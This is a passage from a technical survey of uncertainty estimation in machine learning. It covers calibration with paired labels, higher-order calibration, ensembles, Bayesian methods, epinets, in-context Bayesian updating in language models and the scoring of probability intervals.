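| Pair network with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Standard pair network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP without pairs | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

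(An epinet is a small added network that varies the prediction according to a random input.)

Comparison with the ensemble shows most clearly what training on pairs contributes. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder variant while its reported variance stayed at 0.014, whereas the uncertainty reported by the networks trained on pairs rose along with their errors. Training on pairs did not make the predictions worse, as SNGP classified 94.9% of the original images correctly with or without pairs.

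The evidential network's score is less informative about its uncertainty estimates than it looks. Whenever people disagreed about a label, the network's regularisation pushed it towards giving every class almost the same probability, even classes that nobody had chosen, so its probabilities were already far from the truth. Its reported variance also cannot exceed about 0.023 for any one of ten classes, because the parameters of its Dirichlet distribution always add up to at least ten.

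The pair networks sometimes overfitted this small data set and produced negative variances, which no group of true probabilities can have. Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage this. The experiment does not show how well the method would work with only two labels per image, because each training step drew a new random pair from the three or fifty-odd labels available.

### Digits of pi and a frozen lake

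The same method works for text, because a language model can read a question and one response before predicting another. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training example included two randomly chosen true statements about the digit's name, its spelling, its number of letters or whether it is even. Requests about early digits were more common, so the model learned those digits but not the later ones.

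The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight. It gave the sentence "That is 8" a probability of 1.92%, and 1.94% after seeing the same sentence, so $C$ was 0.99. It had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5% for that digit, and 4.8% after seeing the sentence, so $C$ was 0.53. The guess would rank above the known fact by probability alone. The ratio $C$ corrects this because the many possible phrasings reduce $m$ and $q$ alike.

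The ratios for the unknown digit are also about right. If a sentence is true of a fraction $f$ of the possible digits, and the source uses it equally often whenever it is true, then $C$ should equal $f$. The model's ratio was 0.094 for spelling out "seven", which is true of one digit in ten. It was 0.28 for "spelled with 5 letters", which is true of three, seven and eight, and 0.53 for "even", which is true of half the digits.

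For a wider test, Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits and grouped the statements by $C$. The share of false statements in a group was generally slightly below $1 - C$, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by the ratio also let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by probability, length-adjusted probability, or how often repeated samples agreed in meaning.

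Some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, because seeing an answer can never lower the probability that such a model assigns to a repeat. Values slightly above 1 were mostly harmless, such as the 1.2 for one correct spelling of "eight". But the ratio was about 4,900 for the garbled sentence "That's spelled E two" and about 15,000 for a statement that the 236th digit is spelled with eight letters. The model had sampled these errors by chance, and after seeing them it still predicted a sensible second response.

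Johnson and colleagues suggest rejecting any answer whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction, which catches the extreme cases. The proof does not apply here because it assumes calibration over all pairs of sentences, including sentences that never occur in training.

In the third task, Frozen Lake, an agent moves across a grid to reach a goal. It can take a shortcut over a lake, but one patch of ice is unsafe, and its location changes each time. The training data are pairs of routes from experts who always know where the patch is, but the model sees it only half the time. A model that imitated the experts would cross the lake at random when it could not see the patch, because experts often cross.

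Both experts in a pair face the same lake. If the first crosses at a particular spot, the ice there is safe, and the second is more likely to cross there too. A route over the ice therefore has a low $C$ for a model that cannot see the patch. Johnson and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on such pairs and rejected every route whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05. In the routes they plotted, the model used the shortcut when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when it was hidden. The rule also rejected some safe routes when the patch was visible. No training example showed anyone falling through the ice, so the model learned which routes were risky only from how the experts' choices varied together.

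### More than two outcomes per case

Pairs of outcomes can be used to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, but not the rest of their distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stronger standard, *higher-order calibration*, which a model meets if the second-order distribution it reports equals the actual distribution of true probabilities over all cases that receive the same report. Any measure of aleatoric uncertainty calculated from the report, such as expected entropy, then equals the true average over those cases. Conversely, they prove that a model must be higher-order calibrated if its report gives the correct average for every concave measure of uncertainty.

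To approximate this standard with real data, they use $k$-snapshots, which are sets of $k$ independent outcomes for one case. They turn each snapshot into a histogram, so four tosses with three heads become "75% heads". A model is *$k$-th-order calibrated* if it correctly predicts how these histograms are distributed within each group. Ordinary calibration is the case $k = 1$, and Johnson and colleagues' method is the case $k = 2$.

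Their Theorem 3.4 limits how far such a model can be from full higher-order calibration. If its $k$-th-order error is $\epsilon$ and there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible outcomes, its higher-order error is at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

The error is the average distance that probability must move to turn the reported distribution into the true one. The distance between two predictions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. The second term arises because the observed frequency of each outcome in $k$ trials differs from its true probability by at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ on average.

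This bound shrinks slowly. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 100 tosses of each coin, or 2,500 labels per image when there are ten classes. The distance between two predictions is never more than 2, so the bound for ten classes is uninformative with fewer than seven labels per image.

Small snapshots are still useful because their predictions determine the first $k$ moments of the true probabilities. For two possible outcomes, Theorem 3.5 guarantees that the estimate of the $i$-th moment is off by at most $i\epsilon/2$. Entropy depends on all the moments, but a polynomial can approximate it. In Ahdritz and colleagues' guarantee for entropy, the required $k$ grows roughly as the accuracy to the power 1.4, and the number of cases needed grows exponentially with $k$.

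Extra outcomes can also narrow the range that must contain most of the true probabilities. Using only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of the true probabilities in a group are within about 4.5 standard deviations of the mean prediction. With four outcomes per case, the fourth moment can be used instead, which shrinks the guaranteed range to about 2.8 standard deviations if the true probabilities have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

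### Adding honest variances after training

A developer can use snapshots with an existing classifier without retraining it. Ahdritz and colleagues group cases by the classifier's ordinary prediction, then collect snapshots for a separate calibration set. The new report for each group is the collection of histograms observed in it. For example, if a group of coins has a 50% prediction and the two flips of each coin always match, the report is half 0% and half 100%.

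They also calculate how many snapshots this takes. To get the $k$-th-order error of a group below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to collect

$$N = \frac{2\left(M\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}{\epsilon^2}$$

snapshots from that group, where $M$ is the number of different histograms that $k$ outcomes can produce. The table gives the results for an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

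| Possible outcomes | Outcomes per case | Different histograms | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | about 12.8 million |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and simple quantities can need far fewer cases. For example, the general guarantee requires about 74,000 pairs to estimate a group's average of $4\theta(1-\theta)$, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1, to within 0.1. But twice the share of pairs that disagree estimates this average directly, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, then requires only about 740 pairs.

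Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 45,000 photographs with one label each. They used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10H for calibration and the other 5,000 for testing. They grouped images by the class the network rated most likely and by the probability it gave that class, in steps of ten percentage points. This made 100 groups with an average of 50 calibration images each, far fewer than the guarantee requires. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty still became more accurate as $k$ increased, with a clear benefit from going beyond pairs.

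Among the images with the most extreme reports, those with mostly epistemic uncertainty were typically easy for people but unusual, such as closely cropped objects or objects seen from odd angles. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were usually blurry or ambiguous. A few of these looked clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms, but annotators had disagreed about them.

A drawback of this grouping is that it can put two images together even though the network gave them different probabilities for the less likely classes. The new report doesn't distinguish between them and counts the differences as epistemic uncertainty. Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer snapshots.

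*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth curves instead of fixed groups. Its method starts with any model that reports a mean and a variance, such as an ensemble, and adds a little random noise to both numbers. It then fits two curves that take the noisy numbers as input. The first predicts how often one outcome is positive, which gives a corrected mean $\eta_1$. The second predicts how often both outcomes in a pair are positive, which gives a corrected second moment $\eta_2$. The new variance is $\eta_2 - \eta_1^2$. The method is called second-order Platt scaling, after a common method for correcting ordinary probabilities.

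The noise makes the problem solvable because, without it, almost every case could have a unique report, leaving no similar cases to compare. With a fixed amount of noise, the error in measuring a model's second-order calibration falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The guarantee applies to the model with the noise included, so users have to keep adding the noise when they run the model.

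One simulation used an ensemble of 20 networks, deliberately undertrained on only 24 examples. The ensemble's reported variances had a correlation of just 0.10 with the true ones. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. That error adds the mistakes in the mean and the second moment, so part of the reduction came from correcting the mean.

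Another simulation shows why the size of the variance can matter as well as the ranking. A clinic can send patients with predictions near 50% to a specialist panel at a cost of 0.06 each. The panel does not help patients who are truly ambiguous. The others belong to hidden subtypes with a probability of 12% or 88%, and referring them is worth about 0.23 after costs. The uncorrected reports ranked the patients correctly but understated the variance of the second group, so when the clinic required an expected gain of more than about 0.06, it referred none of the patients who would have benefited.

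Ciosek and colleagues also used real votes from 20 workers on each of 300 questions about the sentiment of weather-related text. The task was to find questions on which two new workers would disagree. The top 5% of questions ranked by corrected variance had 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for a method that corrected only the mean and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. However, the researchers constructed the reports themselves so that neither the mean nor the variance score was informative alone. The result shows that the correction can extract information from a report, but it doesn't show that real models' reports contain that information.

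### Numerical outcomes

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) extends pair training to regression. The network predicts a normal distribution for one measurement, then a distribution for a second measurement given the value of the first. If the network is calibrated on pairs, the covariance between its two predicted measurements equals the variance of the true means across the cases it treats alike.

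To calculate the covariance, they draw measurements $y_1, \ldots, y_M$ from the network's own prediction for $x$ and feed each one back in. If $\mu(x)$ is the original mean prediction and $\mu(x \mid y_j)$ is the mean after seeing $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j\,\mu(x\mid y_j) - \mu(x)^2.$$

The first experiment used 1,000 generated pairs of points around a known curve, with the most noise in the middle. A network trained on real pairs reported little epistemic uncertainty there, and adding noise did not change this. A network trained on two copies of each measurement reported a false peak of epistemic uncertainty where the noise was greatest.

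Foglia and colleagues then trained the network on wind-tunnel measurements of the forces on a model wing at four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second. At 4.7 metres per second, a speed not used in training, the share of variation that the network explained fell from 99% to 83%, and the average size of the covariance rose thirteenfold, though it varied a lot between runs. With recordings of drone propellers, they left all propellers with a certain number of blades out of the training data. The covariance rose by 139% when they left out two-bladed propellers, which were at the edge of the range, and by 49% when they left out three-bladed ones, for which the network could interpolate.

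The rankings are sensible, but the theory does not explain them, because it assumes a calibrated network and these tests used conditions absent from training. The paired measurements also may not be independent, because both measurements in each pair came from the same recording, which lasted ten seconds in the wind-tunnel tests. If a sensor was slightly off during a recording, both measurements shared the error, and the network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty about the wing or the propeller would include the variation in that error between recordings.

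### An average over cases

All these guarantees apply to groups of cases, not individual ones. Suppose a bag contains 990 fair coins and 10 two-headed ones, which the model cannot tell apart. An honest report of the probability of heads has a mean of 50.5% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. This is correct for the bag as a whole, but someone who draws a two-headed coin gets the same report, and its mean is 49.5 points too low for that coin.

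The guarantees also depend on how people choose the cases. Johnson and colleagues prove that their bounds still hold if someone selects cases using only the model's predictions, for instance by acting only when the reported variance is small. The bounds can fail if the selection uses information that the model lacks. For example, if a doctor consults the model only about scans that look odd, the true probabilities for those scans may vary more than they do across all the scans that the model treats alike.

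The same problem arises when the inputs change. In a simple test with one input variable, Johnson and colleagues' pair network correctly estimated high uncertainty where the curve was too complicated for it to fit, but it was overconfident outside the range of the training data. They suggest combining pair training with a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, as in the SNGP version of their image classifier.

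Johnson and colleagues use held-out pairs of binary outcomes to check whether a model is calibrated. For each pair, they multiply the two prediction errors and divide by the reported variance, or by a small minimum value if the variance is smaller. An average of 2 would suggest that the variances are about half as large as they should be. Multiplying the variances by an upper confidence limit for this average gives ranges that contain the true probability in most cases, whatever the model and the data. A theorem by Barber shows that with only one outcome per case, any range with this guarantee must usually stretch to 0 or 1.

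The check can take a lot of data. The example Johnson and colleagues plot uses a million pairs. A low minimum value makes the ranges too wide if the model is slightly miscalibrated, and a high minimum value makes them equally wide for every case.

The main expense is labeling. With a budget of 100,000 labels, a developer can label 100,000 images once or 50,000 images twice, and the second option gives the network fewer examples. The comparison on CIFAR-10H does not measure the effect of having fewer images, because every method trained on the same ones. Ahdritz and colleagues list the trade-off between more cases and more labels per case as an open question. Correcting a finished model requires fewer repeated labels than training on pairs from the start, because only the calibration set needs them.

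## Do ensembles, Bayesian methods and multi-sample losses avoid the limit?

Labeling every case twice is expensive, and some outcomes happen only once. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore collect many predictions instead of many outcomes. They train several networks, or draw several random predictions from one network, and report the variance of the predictions as the epistemic variance. Whether this report is honest depends on what makes the predictions differ.

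### Many predictions and one outcome

Suppose a model makes $M$ predictions for a coin, $p_1, \ldots, p_M$, with mean $\bar p$, and somebody then tosses the coin once, with result $y$. If the training loss scores only the averaged prediction, $(\bar p - y)^2$, the spread of the predictions has no effect on the loss.

Training can instead score each prediction and average the scores, which adds the same variance penalty as the simplest evidential loss. To see why, write each error as $p_i - y = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$. When we square this and average over the predictions, the cross terms cancel, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

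$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (p_i-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions. Two predictions of 50% have an average loss of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, but predictions of 30% and 70% have an average loss of 0.29. Hofman and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the reduction in loss that a forecaster expects from learning the true probability before predicting. For the Brier score, this is the same variance, so the averaged loss penalises the quantity that the model is supposed to report.

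A designer could offset the penalty by subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance to reward disagreement, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the honest spread the unique best one. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best predictions for a fair coin all agree. If it is above 1, half of them should be 0% and half 100%. At exactly 1, the variance drops out and the amount of spread again makes no difference to the loss.

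Drawing a thousand predictions instead of ten doesn't help either. It estimates the same average more precisely, but there is still only one toss to compare it with.

### Why the members of an ensemble disagree

In a deep ensemble, each network trains separately on the same data. This is equivalent to minimising the average of their losses, because each network's loss depends only on its own predictions. If every network could reach the lowest possible loss on a large data set, they would all make the same predictions for cases like those in the data. Any remaining disagreement comes from differences in starting weights, data order, architecture, or the training sample, if each network gets a different one.

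The loss also doesn't constrain predictions on inputs unlike any in the training data. Ensemble members can fit the data equally well and still disagree about such inputs, which is why ensembles are useful for detecting them.

For a coin, each ensemble member can be a single number, its predicted probability of heads. Training moves every member to the observed frequency of heads, whatever number it started from, so the variance between members is zero after any number of tosses. The members disagree if each one instead trains on a bootstrap sample, a set of $n$ tosses drawn with replacement from the original $n$. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the original tosses were heads, the variance between members is then $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$. The table compares these variances with the Bayesian answer.

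| Tosses | Heads | Different starting values | Bootstrap samples | Bayesian with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0059 |

Resampling makes the disagreement between ensemble members shrink at the right rate as data accumulate. But it fails when a coin has landed heads ten times in a row, because every resample also contains only heads, so every member assigns tails zero probability.

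For networks, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate the variance that comes from the training procedure, such as random starting weights, from the variance that comes from which data happened to be collected. A deep ensemble trains all its members on one data set, so it can capture only the procedural part. To measure both parts, they generated 20 independent data sets from a known curve and trained ten networks on each. They then compared the variance of all 200 predictions with what eight standard methods reported after training on a single data set. These are averages over the test points for five of the methods:

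| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

(The last two methods approximate a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights.)

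The deep ensemble's variance shrinks with more data, but it is less than a third of the reference even with 500 points. The bootstrap ensemble should capture both parts but does no better. Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fall below the reference, but in their table both Bayesian approximations are far above it. They attribute the high Bayesian values in small samples to a failure to learn the curve. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, which would be a mistake with the two Bayesian approximations.

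### Bias that looks like noise

Even a perfect estimate of the variance between retrained models would miss errors that all of them share. Suppose every coin has a number between 0 and 1 scratched on it. Coins numbered between 0.25 and 0.75 land heads 90% of the time, and the rest land heads 10% of the time. A logistic model's predicted probability can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as the number increases. The coins are symmetric around 0.5, so the best fit is a flat 50%.

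With enough coins, every member of an ensemble of such models predicts about 50%, whatever its starting weights and whichever sample it trains on. The ensemble therefore gives an epistemic variance of almost zero and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.25. But every prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points, which is a squared error of 0.16, and the actual aleatoric uncertainty is 0.09. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate includes the models' error as well as the randomness in the coins. More data makes the members agree more closely but doesn't reduce this error. A Bayesian posterior over the same logistic models also converges on a prediction of 50% for every coin.

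Jiménez and colleagues argue that for large networks, which can fit almost any curve, the more important source of shared error is regularisation. Techniques such as weight decay and early stopping keep a network from fitting noise, but they also smooth over real detail. Many regression networks output both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, and training fits the noise variance to the squared errors. If the true mean is $f(x)$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$, the network learns to report

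$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

The curve in the experiment oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of ten networks failed to follow the oscillations, and on the left it reported too much noise and too little epistemic uncertainty.

Averaged over all test points, the ensemble's error in estimating the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.235 with 100 training points to 0.122 with 500, but Jiménez and colleagues found that the problem on the left persisted. With 500 points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.10, while its reported variance corresponds to a typical disagreement of only about 0.06.

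### Epistemic calibration scores for ensembles

Hoarau tested similar methods for epistemic calibration, which is met whenever the mean prediction is right for all cases with the same second-order report. Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, one per class, and sorted the test images into 100 groups by the predictions of all the members. Within each group, the score compares the average reported variance with the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the observed frequency.

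The error was about 0.01 for a deep ensemble of ten networks and about 0.04 for a random forest averaging 100 decision trees. The error of Bayesian logistic regression rounded to 0.00 on nine of the tasks but was 0.24 for recognizing trucks. On simple generated data, the random forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50.

Because the criterion checks only the mean, the error for a group of identical reports is the squared gap between the mean prediction and the frequency. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points, and an error of 0.24 to about 49.

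When grouped reports are similar but not identical, the score averages each ensemble member's predictions within a group before measuring the spread between members. This removes some of their disagreement, but the score still counts the reported variance in full. The mismatch may explain part of the random forest's high error, since individual trees make erratic predictions.

Repeated labels do test the spread, and on CIFAR-10H an ensemble's reported variance failed to rise with its actual error.

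### What a Bayesian posterior needs

Bayesian inference derives its spread from Bayes' rule, not from a loss that rewards honesty. It starts with a second-order belief, called the prior, and a model of how outcomes arise. Bayes' rule combines these with the data to give the posterior, which is the belief that someone should hold after seeing the data. If the prior and the model are what the reporter really believes, the posterior automatically meets the belief standard.

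The spread depends on the prior as well as the data. After five heads in ten tosses, someone who started with a uniform prior should report a variance of 0.019. Someone who started out fairly sure the coin was close to fair, with a Beta(100, 100) prior, should report 0.0012. Both reports are honest, and the ten tosses don't show which prior was better founded.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that learning a second-order prediction requires a prior. We can test this with the two coin factories, one making only fair coins and the other making two-headed and two-tailed coins at random. Suppose someone thinks a shipment is equally likely to come from either factory, and tosses each coin once. Single tosses provide no evidence about which factory made the coins, so the odds are still even after a million coins. The epistemic variance for the next coin is 0 if it came from the first factory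 and 1/4 if it came from the second, so this person reports the average, 1/8, however many coins they toss. Someone who started with odds of nine to one on the fair factory always reports 0.025. With one toss per coin, the prior determines the whole report, as Bengs and colleagues would expect.

If each coin is tossed twice, however, a single mismatched pair rules out the second factory, and ten matching pairs multiply the odds of the second factory over the first by 1,024. The prior soon stops mattering unless it excluded one of the factories from the start. A developer could also skip the prior and estimate the variance by counting how often pairs match, as the methods for second-order calibration do. So the conclusion holds for single outcomes but not in general.

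In large networks, it is also unclear whose belief the prior expresses. The prior is usually a distribution over millions of weights, about which nobody has an opinion, and Jiménez and colleagues call the choice of prior quite arbitrary. Exact inference is impossible at that scale, and approximations that need less computation often explore only the region around one solution. Their output is then neither the posterior implied by the stated prior nor a measured spread of true probabilities.

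### Predicting several cases together

A prior can do more with single outcomes if it links different cases. Suppose two coins have true probabilities of heads $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and a forecaster's mean predictions for them are $m_1$ and $m_2$. The forecaster's probability that both land heads is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_1\theta_2] = m_1 m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

A log loss on the two results together therefore rewards the forecaster for reporting the right covariance, even though each coin is tossed only once. If we assume that the coins share the same bias, the covariance equals the epistemic variance, because tossing the second coin is equivalent to tossing the first one again.

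If the biases are unrelated, the covariance is zero regardless of each coin's variance, so beliefs A and B tie again. If each coin's bias is partly shared with its batch and partly its own, the joint loss reveals only the variance of the shared part.

*From Predictions to Decisions* shows why the dependence matters even to someone who doesn't care about epistemic uncertainty itself. In its example, a service recommends two of four films to a user whose tastes it doesn't know. Half of all users love the first film and hate the second, and the other half do the reverse. The third and fourth films each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user. These two are the best choices if each film is judged separately, but about 13% of users would like neither. If the service recommends the first two instead, nearly every user will like at least one.

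*Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that a model with perfect predictions for single cases can still do no better than random guessing in some decisions. With two tosses, the construction amounts to a game in which a player scores one point if exactly one of two guesses is right. A player with belief B guesses heads once and tails once and always wins. A player who treats the tosses as independent expects half a point from any pair of guesses, so has no reason to choose a winning pair.

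Good joint predictions rule out such failures. Let $d$ be the gap between a model's expected joint log loss and that of a perfect Bayesian. If rewards range from 0 to 1, choosing the action that looks best under the model's joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$ compared with the Bayesian's choice. A gap of 0.005 therefore lowers it by at most 0.1.

These guarantees are averages over many possible worlds, but a network trained on one data set has data from only one of them. If all its coins come from a single factory with a shared bias, the network learns that bias. To learn how unsure to be after ten tosses from a new factory, it must train on data from many factories. Each factory is then a case, and its coins supply the repeated outcomes.

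#### Epinets

*Epistemic Neural Networks* uses the joint log loss only to test models and trains them on ordinary single labels. Its *epinet*, which varies a classifier's prediction according to a random input, consists of a trainable network and a prior network that keeps its initial random weights.

The prior network supplies the disagreement before training. The training loss averages over random inputs, so it penalises disagreement on the training data, and the trainable part learns to cancel the prior network there. The cancellation is incomplete away from the training data, and the remaining disagreement is the reported uncertainty. Its size depends on how the designer scaled the prior network. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure that also adds noise to the labels provably approaches the exact Bayesian posterior if the designer matches the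 added noise and the penalty on large weights to the true noise and the prior.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Each test batch contained ten images, made by repeating two. One version of the test cropped and flipped every copy but kept the original's label. Copied labels reward a network for treating all its uncertainty as epistemic. This may do little harm on ImageNet, because people nearly always give the same picture the same label. On CIFAR-10H, which has independent labels, an epinet greatly understated its error.

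### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Language models train on a huge number of different sequences, which is much more like seeing many factories than one. Their training should therefore reward them for learning from earlier items at the right speed. Researchers have tested whether models learn at that speed during in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

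*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property, which every Bayesian forecaster of such data has. If the forecaster imagines further tosses using their own probabilities, the imagined results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the next prediction. For example, someone with belief C gives heads a probability of 2/3 after imagining a head and 1/3 after imagining a tail. They imagine each result half the time, so the average is still 1/2.

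A model with this property also has a second-order belief that its continuations reveal. If it continues a sequence many times, for a thousand tosses each time, the share of heads will be close to 50% every time under belief A and spread evenly from 0% to 100% across continuations under belief C.

Falck and colleagues gave language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, a sequence of 50 coin tosses and had them continue it. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, the predictions drifted more often. GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the later models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests.

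Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread of the continuations shrank with more tosses in the prompt. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025) likewise found that more examples in a prompt reduce a model's measured uncertainty, mainly the epistemic part. Bayesian learning predicts this reduction, but checking whether it is the right size requires a problem with a known answer.

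*BayesBench* (2026) provides one by showing models 100 tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is 25%, 50% or 75%. Predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The benchmark records only the model's probability of heads on the next toss, which is the mean of its belief. If the model updates coherently, comparing its answers before and after an extra head would also give an implied variance, by the formula Johnson and colleagues use for pairs.

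Modern reasoning models can evidently carry out Bayesian calculations when they are given the prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the prompt supplies the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the evidence, and the model has to return the posterior. Modern reasoning models came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had to take into account, while models without reasoning were often inaccurate.

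For an ordinary question, the model must rely on what it learned in training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with earlier answers visible. In their main example, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers drawn separately from the model reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning with a loss that pulls the model's early predictions towards its later ones.

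This loss compares the model only with itself, so it rewards coherence whether or not the answers are right. A model that is certain of a wrong answer repeats it every time and has no drift. On a test of common-sense questions, starting Llama's list with five answers reduced the drift but raised the calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and accuracy) from 0.127 to 0.197. Fine-tuning then reduced the error to 0.067, compared with 0.107 when the model answered once. On a set of science questions, the fine-tuned model's error was 0.085 with five starting answers but 0.194 with one, worse than the 0.125 from asking it directly.

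## Can a different kind of report be scored honestly?

If no loss on single outcomes can reward a model for honestly reporting a second-order distribution, it might still be possible to reward an honest report of something simpler. Researchers have tried this with three kinds of report: a set of probabilities, the model's forecast of its own later estimate, and its prediction of its own loss.

### Sets and intervals of probabilities

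Someone who knows nothing about a coin could report that its chance of heads is between 0 and 1, without saying how likely each value is. Such a set of candidate probabilities is called a *credal set*. Hofman and colleagues point out that uniform distributions stop being uniform when we transform the quantity, a problem credal sets avoid. Belief C treats every bias as equally likely, but it implies a 50% chance that the probability of two heads in a row is below 1/4. The interval from 0 to 1 implies only that this probability is also between 0 and 1.

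Intervals are easy to check against data, but the check is also easy to pass. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who reports 45% to 55% for each of 1,000 coins passes if between 450 and 550 land heads, and one who always reports 0% to 100% passes whatever happens. A useful reward would have to favour narrow intervals without making forecasters narrow them dishonestly.

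Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous score can make the honest interval always the only acceptable report. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) gives a slightly more general version. It assumes that the loss is a single number, depends only on the report and the outcome, and changes continuously with the endpoints of the interval. It also assumes that a report is acceptable if it does at least as well as some acceptable report however the coin lands.

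For a coin, the proof needs only a loop of intervals. Sliding one endpoint at a time takes [0.3, 0.6] to [0.4, 0.6], [0.4, 0.7], [0.3, 0.7] and back. The loss on heads must return to its starting value, so it is the same at some two different intervals, $I$ and $J$. Let $J$ be the one whose loss on tails is no higher. Then $J$ does at least as well as $I$ however the coin lands, so someone whose honest report is $I$ can report $J$ instead with no greater loss. The proof doesn't apply to single probabilities because they lie along a line and form no loop. As the reported chance of heads rises, the Brier loss on heads always falls and the loss on tails always rises.

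Allowing the loss to be discontinuous does not help much. The loop can be as small as we like, so the loss would need jumps in every neighbourhood of intervals, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason for that. The philosopher Jim Joyce would instead assign a set of losses to a set of probabilities. Training can't use this approach, because an optimiser needs a single number to minimise.

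Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler require only that the honest report be among the acceptable ones, not that it be the only one. They add some plausible conditions, such as that one interval must have a lower loss than another if all its members are closer to the truth. They prove that any score meeting these conditions gives each interval the same loss as a single precise probability inside it. If that probability is the midpoint, "exactly 50%" and "anywhere from 0 to 100%" always get the same loss. They concede that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to learn what someone believes. In their view, the width of an interval reflects the quality of the evidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Their proof draws on work by Miriam Schoenfield, who argues that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer an imprecise belief to a precise one.

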